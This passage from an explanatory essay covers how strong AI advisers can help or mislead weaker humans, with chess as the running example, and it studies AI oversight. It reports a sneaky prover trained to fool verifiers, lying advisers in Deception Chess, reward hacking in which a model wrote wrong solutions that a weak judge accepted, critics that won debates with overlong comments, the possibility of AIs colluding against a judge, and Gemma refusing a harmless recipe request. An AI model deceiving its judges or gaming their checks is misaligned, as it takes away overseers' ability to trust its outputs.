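Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a Google model. When Gemma repeatedly guessed a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a given target. Ten random guesses would have had a 69 per cent chance. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied. That word taught the machine a human concept. To go in the other direction, the researchers trained a word for what Gemma itself considers a good answer. Gemma gave its "extremely good" answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for its "extremely not good" ones. When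 asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, it wrote a gushing one, but it refused to write an "extremely not good" one. A reader could learn something about Gemma's taste from this, but the researchers didn't test whether people do.

A new word lets people refer to a concept, but they still have to find out what it means. One way is to ask the model that learned the word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a word that made a model give wrong answers, then had the model fill in a questionnaire about the word. Its responses correctly described the word as a request for incorrect answers. AlphaZero can't fill in a questionnaire, but something similar might work with a system like QUEEN, which connects a chess network to a language model.

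Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest making the model a tutor. Over a long conversation, it would track what the learner knows and where she is confused, and offer help she hadn't thought to ask for. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, chooses puzzles just beyond what she can do alone, and introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" step by step. A tester would measure whether she had learned the concept by how well she could predict which new positions the machine would count as examples. If nobody could read the concept directly from the machine, the tester could check whether her chess rating had gone up.

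Kim and colleagues report no experimental results for their proposal. They warn that models often can't correctly explain their own behavior, and that the method depends on a cooperative model. A tutor that can identify what confuses the club player could also identify which false explanation she is least likely to question. Where deception is a serious risk, Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting the network directly.

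### What the champions brought with them

Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only players at the frontier of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. They write that other learners may need a different kind of teaching. The lesson left several tasks to the learner, and a club player probably couldn't do any of them reliably.

She would have to find the common idea in a handful of unlabelled positions. Even the researchers had trouble with this. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that such labels oversimplify. A phrase like that would help her even less than the motif names helped o3.

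She would then have to understand why AlphaZero's lines are good. They run for many moves and end with a verdict such as "White is better", which explains no more to her than the +0.80 did. Unlike her, a champion can look at the final position and see what White has gained.

She would also need to know the ordinary principles well enough to judge when to break them. The bishop manoeuvre makes sense to someone who knows why players normally develop a piece in one move, how a pawn on h6 affects the king's safety, and how much a queen is worth. A club player who learned only "give up the queen for a bishop and a knight" would lose many games. Even champions found this difficult. In one puzzle after the lesson, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could try to stay ahead in material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space. According to the preprint, players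 often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

Machine-only concepts are probably the wrong place for her to start. She is about as far behind Carlsen as Carlsen is behind Stockfish, so people already have words for many of the ideas she lacks and know how to teach them. An AI tutor might help her most with those. To test whether she could later learn something like the bishop manoeuvre, researchers could teach it to amateurs in stages and compare them with others who spent the same time on ordinary puzzles. The Island Game suggests that they should also watch for players who get worse.

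## Should the AI recommend its best strategy or one the listener can carry out?

If the club player can't learn the idea behind the engine's best move, her adviser could recommend a slightly weaker move that she already knows how to handle. Whether that is better advice depends on who plays the rest of the game. Here is an invented example with two possible moves:

| | Chance of winning if every later move is exact | Chance of winning if the club player plays on |
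|---|---|---|
| Move A | 80% | 40% |
| Move B | 65% | 60% |

Suppose an engine recommends move A over move B to a player because its evaluation assumes that both sides will play their best moves from then on. If the engine guides her for the rest of the game, she has an 80 per cent chance of winning with A and 65 per cent with B. If she plays on alone, her chances are 40 per cent with A and 60 per cent with B. If q is the probability that the engine will advise her to the end, A wins with probability 0.4 + 0.4q and B with probability 0.6 + 0.05q. A is therefore better only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

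A good explanation could also make A the better advice, but it would have to raise the 40 per cent by more than 20 points. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the book's solutions raised the students' average by only about nine points.

The same problem arises outside chess. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) analyses what happens when people follow only some of an algorithm's recommendations. In one example, the algorithm recommends a course of action slightly better than the person's usual one. For a doctor, this might be a newly introduced treatment. The recommended course leads through a situation that the doctor normally avoids and would handle badly. In this example, the usual practice is worth 0.50 and following every recommendation is worth 0.55. A doctor who follows each recommendation with probability θ, and otherwise acts from habit,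 gets 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). At θ = 0.9 that is 0.455, which is worse than ignoring every recommendation.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large in other examples, and show how to compute the best recommendations for a given θ. They describe a case from Alibaba's warehouses, where researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where packers would probably have overruled the algorithm. Packers then deviated from the advice 19.3 per cent less, and packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

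### Predicting what the listener will do

To fill in the right-hand column, an adviser has to predict the club player's mistakes. Stockfish is poorly suited to this because it looks for the best move, which is often not the one a person would play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict human moves. Maia is based on AlphaZero's design, but it learned only from human games and doesn't search. Each of the original networks learned from players in one rating range, so Maia 1100 imitates players rated about 1100. An adviser could have a Maia network of the club player's strength play on from A and from B a few hundred times and count the wins.

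Predictions of human moves have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 884,049 positions from online blitz games. The original Maia predicted the human's move 51.6 per cent of the time, Maia-2 52.0 per cent and the new Maia-3 57.1 per cent. Maia-3 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The same network design added more than 100 Elo points to the engine Leela, so the design is useful for both columns of the table.

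Even at 57 per cent accuracy, Maia-3 would predict five of her moves in a row only about 6 per cent of the time if its errors were independent (0.571^5). An adviser therefore needs realistic probabilities for her possible moves, and the usual test, move-prediction accuracy, doesn't measure those. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises it for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions. Suppose 60 per cent of players at her level find the one good reply after move A and the rest blunder. A model that always predicts the most common move will score a respectable 60 per cent but treat A as perfectly safe.

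*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which paired Maia with Leela, found that Maia had a clear preference for captures and checks, as people do, but didn't share the human reluctance to move backwards. The club player's mistake was to capture a knight when a quiet king move was better. But predicting such a mistake doesn't explain it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) investigates whether a network that imitates a weak player still holds the knowledge that would support a stronger move. If it does, its mistakes may have different causes from hers, and it would be a poor guide to which explanation would help her.

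### Engines built for a weak partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), by Hamade and colleagues, tested whether an engine can do better by taking a weak partner into account. Each side in their games was a team of one strong engine and one Maia 1100. They used two formats:

- In the tag team, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. An engine that starts a plan needing three more exact moves has only a one-in-eight chance of making all three itself.
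- In hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses the move.

One team's strong engine was Leela, which plays as if it would make every later move itself. The other team had one of three engines that the researchers had adapted to the partnership. These were their scores in the tag team against the team led by Leela, where 50 per cent would be an even result:

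| Adapted engine | How it allows for Maia | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Includes Maia's likely moves in its search | 56.5% |
| Expector | Looks a short way ahead and picks the move with the best expected result, given who might move next | 66.5% |
| Attuned | Learned from games played in the team format | 55.0% |

In hand and brain, the adapted engines scored between about 55 and 60 per cent. But when they played ordinary chess against Leela without a partner, they scored between 0.5 and 14 per cent, a deficit of roughly 315 to 920 points by the Elo formula. By the same formula, the Expector's result in the tag team corresponds to an advantage of about 120 points. So the engine that plays best alone isn't the best partner for a weaker player.

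The result is harder to apply to advice because the opposing team also included a Maia. An engine can gain by helping its partner or by tricking the opposing Maia into mistakes, and Hamade and colleagues examined both. The club player benefits reliably only from the help, since a stronger opponent may not fall for the tricks.

The adaptation was also fairly specific to the partner. When the researchers replaced the standard Maia with models of 23 individual players, the median score was 53.3 per cent, and the adapted engines failed with a weak partner with a different style. An AI adviser would therefore need a good model of its listener. A newer system, Maia4All, makes this more practical by matching a new player to others whose games it already has, so it needs only a few games from the new player.

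No humans played in these team games. People have played alongside Maia in other research, such as *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), but Maia played at ordinary club strength there. No one has yet tested whether a superhuman engine adapted to human partners would help real club players more than Leela does.

Occasional advice from an engine can also help a weaker player a great deal. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) considers a player who has White against an equal opponent and secretly receives a strong engine's advice on a few well-chosen moves. One piece of advice raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raised it to 0.91. At many of those moments, the best move presumably won something immediately, so the best strategy was also one the player could carry out. The two conflict when the player has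 to earn the advantage through later moves.

### What checkable advice costs

Move B is better than A for a club player who plays on alone, so she loses nothing by getting the "weaker" advice. But she still has to trust the adviser for the figures in the table. If she accepts only advice she can check, she may have to give up stronger advice that she could have followed.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured this cost on grade-school mathematics problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions. A small one with about a thousandth of the computing power behind its training, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. The training alternated between the two:

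1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover received one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, went into the verifier's training material for the next round.

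The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and can't be fooled by a sneaky prover of the same kind. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors the verifier would miss.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they had trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as those of the model before training, but its accuracy improved only half as much as the other prover's, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating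 Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover got 60 per cent of answers correct and the other prover 80 per cent.

The method also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. They became worse at spotting its errors over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

### Letting a second model do the explaining

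The tax may exist partly because one model has to do two jobs, which Kim and Lee split between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Training rewards the translator for being convincing when the answer is right and penalizes it for being convincing when the answer is wrong.

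The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A prover trained in much the same way as Kirchner and colleagues' got only 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee point out that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its low score. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people could check the translations.

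A translator can help only if a checkable version of the answer exists. Every correct answer to a school mathematics problem has one, because somebody can write out the steps. The king move's +0.80 score may not have one, since it depends on a network's evaluation of an undecided position. A translator could put that evaluation into clear sentences, but the club player still couldn't check it.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning with a method similar to the tag team. They gave small language models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. Across 12 open models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the more accurate models tended to be less useful to the small ones (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh in usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking,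 whose reasoning was long and rather repetitive, was among the three most accurate and came first in usefulness, so it seems that only some strong models leave out steps.

### Does the price grow with the AI's advantage?

One argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that a strong adviser is of little use if the listener can't tell when it is wrong. The loss may also shrink as methods improve, as Kim and Lee's result suggests. A stronger AI can search through more good moves for one the listener is able to check, and it may also get better at explaining.

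The opposing argument is that limiting the AI to advice the listener can check sacrifices more as the AI improves, because her ability to check stays about the same. Suppose the best move the club player can check wins 60 per cent of the time. She gives up 5 percentage points if the engine's best move wins 65 per cent of the time, but 30 if it wins 90 per cent. She also rejects the moves she needed an adviser for, because she would never have justified them herself. Professionals could not have justified AlphaGo's Move 37 in advance, and Kulveit's Go master grew weaker by playing only what he could defend. Asimov Press's *The Legibility Problem* raises the same worry about science, where AI systems may express new knowledge in concepts that don't correspond to human ones.

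There is little direct evidence on which side is right. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier and found that training worked about equally well when it was between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to check. The method seems to fail below a certain verifier size rather than get steadily worse as the verifier shrinks. The researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task, but they can't rule out poor training settings. They tested only school mathematics, so nobody knows where a club player and Stockfish would fall on this scale.

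Over time, an AI that recommends only moves the listener can already handle may also keep her from seeing the ones that would teach her more. A *Nature* commentary on the chess teams, quoted in Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI*, recommends judging an AI's output by whether people can act on it productively, but adds that professions also need to keep their capacity to innovate. Go professionals improved after seeing the strongest programs' moves. However, a commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, when players can copy moves they have memorised.

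The adviser could offer her both, recommending B for tonight's tournament game, when she will be on her own, and showing her A afterwards, when losing doesn't matter and she can try the difficult follow-up as often as she likes.

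## Can a weaker listener tell which of two advisers is right?

When an AI chooses between move A and move B on the club player's behalf, she has to assume that it is trying to help her win. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment without that assumption. She would get, at random, either an adviser trying to help her win or one trying to make her lose. Both would play far better than she does. She would know the odds of getting each adviser but not which one she had, and the harmful one would be likely enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it.

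Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the listener wins 50 per cent of her games alone, 90 per cent if she always follows a friendly adviser, and 5 per cent if she always follows a hostile one. If p is the probability that her adviser is friendly, she wins with probability 0.05 + 0.85p by always following the advice. That beats playing alone only if p is above about 53 per cent. But if she can recognise some of the bad advice, listening helps her at a lower p. The lowest p at which she gains from listening therefore measures how well she can tell good advice from bad.

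Miller and colleagues suggest finding this threshold by training AIs in all four roles: the player, the two kinds of adviser and the opponent. It would be more discouraging if the player learned to ignore every adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly than if it ignored only those below 20 per cent. The experiment would have to leave out hopeless positions, because a player with nothing to lose should listen even to an adviser who is probably hostile.

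The friendly adviser's job is also difficult, because the best moves can look bizarre to a person. It may have to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong to the listener. It cannot win her trust by saying it is on her side, since the hostile adviser can say the same thing.

### Advisor games

Miller and colleagues also suggest giving the player both advisers at once and letting them debate. In *Advisor games*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a general version of this. A friendly adviser, who wants the human judge to do well, and an adversarial one, who wants the judge to do badly, each propose a decision. The judge, who doesn't know which is which, questions both and accepts one proposal. A solution is a method for the friendly adviser and a procedure for the judge that together give good results however the adversary behaves.

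Christiano offers this as a definition of an understandable AI. By this standard, an image-recognition program is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

Christiano also points out a serious defect in the definition. The friendly adviser and the judge could agree in advance on a reliable algorithm, such as Stockfish with a fixed amount of search. If the advisers then disagreed about Stockfish's choice, they could repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of the calculation to find where their accounts first differ, until the judge had only one small step to check. The club player would always get Stockfish's move this way, and no adversary could stop her. But she would understand nothing about the move and would have to trust Stockfish, when the game was meant to avoid trusting an algorithm. He considers several extra rules to exclude such solutions and isn't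 satisfied with any of them.

A proposed solution also needs to be tested against a capable adversary. A judge who simply believes the more eloquent adviser will be right as long as the friendly one happens to be more eloquent. Christiano would therefore have other researchers try to build an adversary that defeats the solution, using everything that was used to build the friendly adviser.

### Two games of Deception Chess

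In 2023 a user called Zane organised two games of this kind on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. In each, a weak player faced a computer while three stronger human players advised him. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make him lose, and none could use engines. Zane's *Deception Chess* describes the first game.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800 to 900 | Max, new to chess |
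| Opponent | Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200 to 1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500 to 1600 | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's guess | 70 per cent sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser | Sure that one adviser was lying, but unaware that there were two liars |

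Alex won without working out whom to trust. On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. One of the liars warned that the queen might get trapped and suggested that Zane was plotting against Alex, so Alex played a quieter move. The liar had made up the danger and privately thought Zane's move was best, but an engine check later showed that the danger was real. The liar had saved Alex from a move that might have lost the game, and had gained his trust by doing so.

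Later Zane recommended a pawn push that would have won easily, but it involved a sacrifice, so everyone was suspicious and Alex didn't play it. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to suggest suspicious-looking moves, even good ones. Miller and colleagues had predicted this problem for the friendly adviser.

Alex judged the moves rather than the advisers. He avoided risky positions and took agreement among all three advisers as a good sign. He reported that he could often recognise a good suggestion even though he would never have thought of the move himself, which is encouraging because he was about 700 points weaker than the advisers. Playing alone, he could have expected to score only about 9 per cent against this opponent by the Elo formula, so his win is some evidence that the advice helped. But the computer gave away several pawns, and the liar he trusted had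 done little damage by the time the game was decided.

The second game went worse. Max was unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers were discussing. He couldn't follow lines of more than a move or two, so the advisers argued mostly about general ideas, which made it harder for the honest one to show that his were better. On move 22, with time running out, a liar suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once and lost his queen.

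The participants disagreed about what to conclude from this loss. One commenter thought that a novice who kept confusing the notation would have lost even with three honest advisers. Another replied that real problems also confuse people, and that preventing such mistakes is part of an adviser's job. Both points seem right, but the second makes the result harder to interpret, because one loss isn't enough to separate the effect of the lies from that of the confusion.

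Chess also provides feedback that a listener may not have elsewhere. When Alex got into a bad position, he noted which adviser had recommended the move that led to it. He could have learned more by having the advisers play against each other. Zane wanted to forbid that because the game was meant to imitate a situation in which nobody can do a trial run. A commenter doubted that the rule could be enforced, since two advisers who keep answering each other's moves are already playing a game.

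Two games, with different players and different advisers, can't establish how often a listener would be fooled. One commenter suggested first testing whether a player who gets honest advice from two engines of different strength can tell which is better. Even this may be hard. A player rated 300 points above an opponent scores about 85 per cent over whole games. If a game consisted of 30 equally important moves, the difference visible in a single move would shrink by a factor of √30, to about 55 points, and the better engine would have the better move only about 58 per cent of the time. If games depend mainly on rare blunders, the player would learn nothing from most moves, but almost as much from a critical one as from a whole game.

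### When dishonesty wins followers

Keeping a record of which adviser was right can also mislead a listener. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021), people bet on black or white for 20 rounds. Each round, the participant first chose which of two advisers would place the bet. Both advisers then received the same evidence about which colour was more likely. The participant saw both recommendations and then the winning colour.

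The advisers were computer programs. One always reported the evidence honestly, and the other sometimes recommended the opposite of what the evidence indicated. The dishonest adviser's recommendations were never more likely to be right than the honest one's. It still gained followers over the rounds in seven studies with a total of 802 participants, although the effect was not statistically significant in one study. Groups of five that decided by majority vote also came to favour it, as did pairs who discussed the choice before deciding.

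Participants were most likely to change advisers after losing a bet that the other adviser had advised against. These losses were a weak reason to switch, because they came largely from luck rather than poor advice. If the evidence makes black 55 per cent likely, an honest adviser who recommends black will be wrong 45 per cent of the time. The dishonest adviser's advantage was greatest where the evidence was weakest. In one study, it disappeared where the evidence was strongest and the program no longer contradicted it.

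The club player has some protection that these participants lacked, because after the game she can have an engine check the position to see whether the advice was bad or only unlucky. During the game, she still has to decide which adviser to believe.

### One line instead of the whole tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to help a weak judge decide which of two advisers is right. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Training rewards each AI for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

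An invented chess position shows how this could work. White can either move the king or make a capture. Black has two replies to each move, White has two answers to each reply, and then the game ends.

| White's move | Black's reply | White's first answer | White's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| King move | Rook move | White wins | Black wins |
| King move | Knight move | Black wins | White wins |
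| Capture | Rook move | White wins | White wins |
| Capture | Knight move | Black wins | Black wins |

Alice claims that the king move wins by force, and Bob denies it. Alice therefore picks White's moves and Bob picks Black's. Alice has a winning answer to every reply Bob could choose, so she wins the debate. If she had claimed that the capture wins, Bob would have chosen the knight move and she would have lost. In both cases the judge looks at one final position instead of all eight. A person who knows only what checkmate looks like could do this, even if the tree had billions of branches.

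The method uses a single line of play to stand for the whole tree, which works only if both debaters choose the best branch available at each turn. If Alice defends the king move but then picks the wrong reply to the knight, the judge sees Black win and draws the wrong conclusion.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

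With a single adviser, the answer to a question q is yes if there is some argument x that H accepts. Such questions form the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in any game whose length has a polynomial limit.

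One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, 41,538 in the lower half and 36,960 in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half's count must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check some additions and whether this number is prime.

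The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Irving and colleagues don't expect real systems to meet these conditions, and call the result an analogy. They also worry that people may cling to what they already believe. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge wrongly rejects, neither has a reason to defend it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

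### When the line stops at a quiet position

The invented tree ended in wins and losses, but the club player's main line ends after fifteen moves in a quiet position that she can't judge. If Alice says the position favours White and Bob says it is equal, they still disagree, only now about a position fifteen moves later.

Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to win by showing that a question is too deep to settle. Suppose a debate can last at most 100 moves and Alice argues that this isn't enough. Bob then tries to win within 100 moves while Alice tries to hold out. If she succeeds, the judge should accept that the question remains open. This may well be the right result for the king move. It would protect the club player from false certainty, but she still wouldn't know which move to play.

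The debaters could instead play on until the game is over. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss as a debate about who is winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go, where a novice can't judge AlphaZero's move, but another copy of AlphaZero can answer it, and the novice can count the score once the game ends.

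When the players are imperfect, one game is weak evidence about a small difference between two moves. If the king move really won 57 per cent of games and the capture 51, and there were no draws, it would take about 550 games after each move for the difference to reach two standard errors. If two engines played the games, both moves might lead to draws.

For *AI debate*, a 2023 exercise connected with the Deception Chess games, a chess player wrote arguments for an honest and a deceptive adviser and invited readers to choose between their moves. In one position, the three readers who settled on a move all chose the deceptive adviser's, including one with a US federation rating of 2100. The two moves were close in strength, so this wasn't a serious mistake. One reader, who thought he would be rated about 1450 on Chess.com, at first preferred the honest adviser's move but changed his mind because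 the adviser supported it with a long line that he couldn't check, which made him suspicious. He wrote that beyond about three moves he couldn't rule out hidden traps.

In another position, the same reader could question the advisers. He ended up 75 per cent confident in the deceptive one, whose move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. By the Lichess formula, that lowers White's chance of winning from 68 to 32 per cent. The reader had asked about several lines but had accepted a false claim that one pawn capture was bad for Black. The advisers in this exercise answered only the reader's questions and not each other, so the honest one could not object. Even after checking with Stockfish and looking six moves ahead, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning. An objection might have warned him, but he would still have had to decide whom to believe.

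### Stories the judge couldn't read

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

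*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

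The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Making this adviser more persuasive lowered the accuracy of the language models acting as judges. Making both debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, because the debater with the correct answer gained more. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for this task.

But the judges had help that a chess player wouldn't get. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. A verified quotation that contradicted the other side gave the judge a fact that might settle the question. The club player can already see every piece on the board, but she lacks the ability to judge the position, which a quotation can't give her.

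In later experiments where no such information was hidden from the judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question themselves. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a more everyday setting, in which people judged claims about COVID-19. They couldn't see the scientific articles and had to rely on what the AIs told them about the evidence.

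### Newer experiments with people and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no secret text, argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

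| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the small decline with one adviser is not. But the debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 answering correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups after the intervention is also too small to rule out chance. Voting seems more promising. People who were very confident after a debate were also right more often, and 74 per cent of the judgements made with at least 75 per cent confidence were correct.

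Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, copies in the minority changed their verdicts more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite was true of panels of different models.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, as the club player can see the whole board. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The score gave equal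 weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

In the two other pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks its criticism. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Stockfish would easily meet the first condition as a critic of the club player's advisers. She could check its criticism when it pointed out a blunder that loses a piece within two moves, but not when it called a quiet position slightly worse. In the study, further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

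Debate may be more useful for training an AI than for helping a judge assess a finished one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers.

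The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials it learned to write very long comments and won nearly every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting its comments to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

### How far behind can the judge be?

A club player is rated about 1,700 points below Stockfish, a much wider gap than the one between most judges and debaters in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues found that a model in training learned faster to fool a judge when the judge was weaker, and that an extra round of debate could compensate for this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared many models as judges and debaters. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better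 at misleading them. On another set, neither side's capability made much difference.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen in a chain, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72 per cent of the time succeed together about 52 per cent of the time. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate, and lower rates for stronger systems. Their scale comes from people's preferences between chatbots, so nobody can convert the club player's 1,700 points into it. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge.

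*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) favours having the AIs work together openly when the judge is much weaker than they are. Instead of each trying to persuade the judge, they try to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This helps only if such a point exists, and there may not be one for the king move.

### A flaw that nobody can find

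In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong because he had unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, he may know that her argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, know from a quick test that the number isn't prime. Alice says that it is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to show which, he would have to find a factor. For large enough numbers, there is no publicly known way to do that in a practical amount of time. Since Bob can't refute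 any of the claims, the judge may decide for Alice even though her answer is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in earlier experiments such arguments arose without anyone planning them. A milder form of the problem occurs in chess when a strong player is sure that a sacrifice is unsound but can't find the refutation.

An earlier approach, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), let the honest side win with limited computation, but it required the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a chess strategy, they would have to write out the huge tree of moves that debate was supposed to avoid.

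In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw; he estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to pick a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the end, a person checks one small claim. Alice gains only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and her gain depends on how large the error was.

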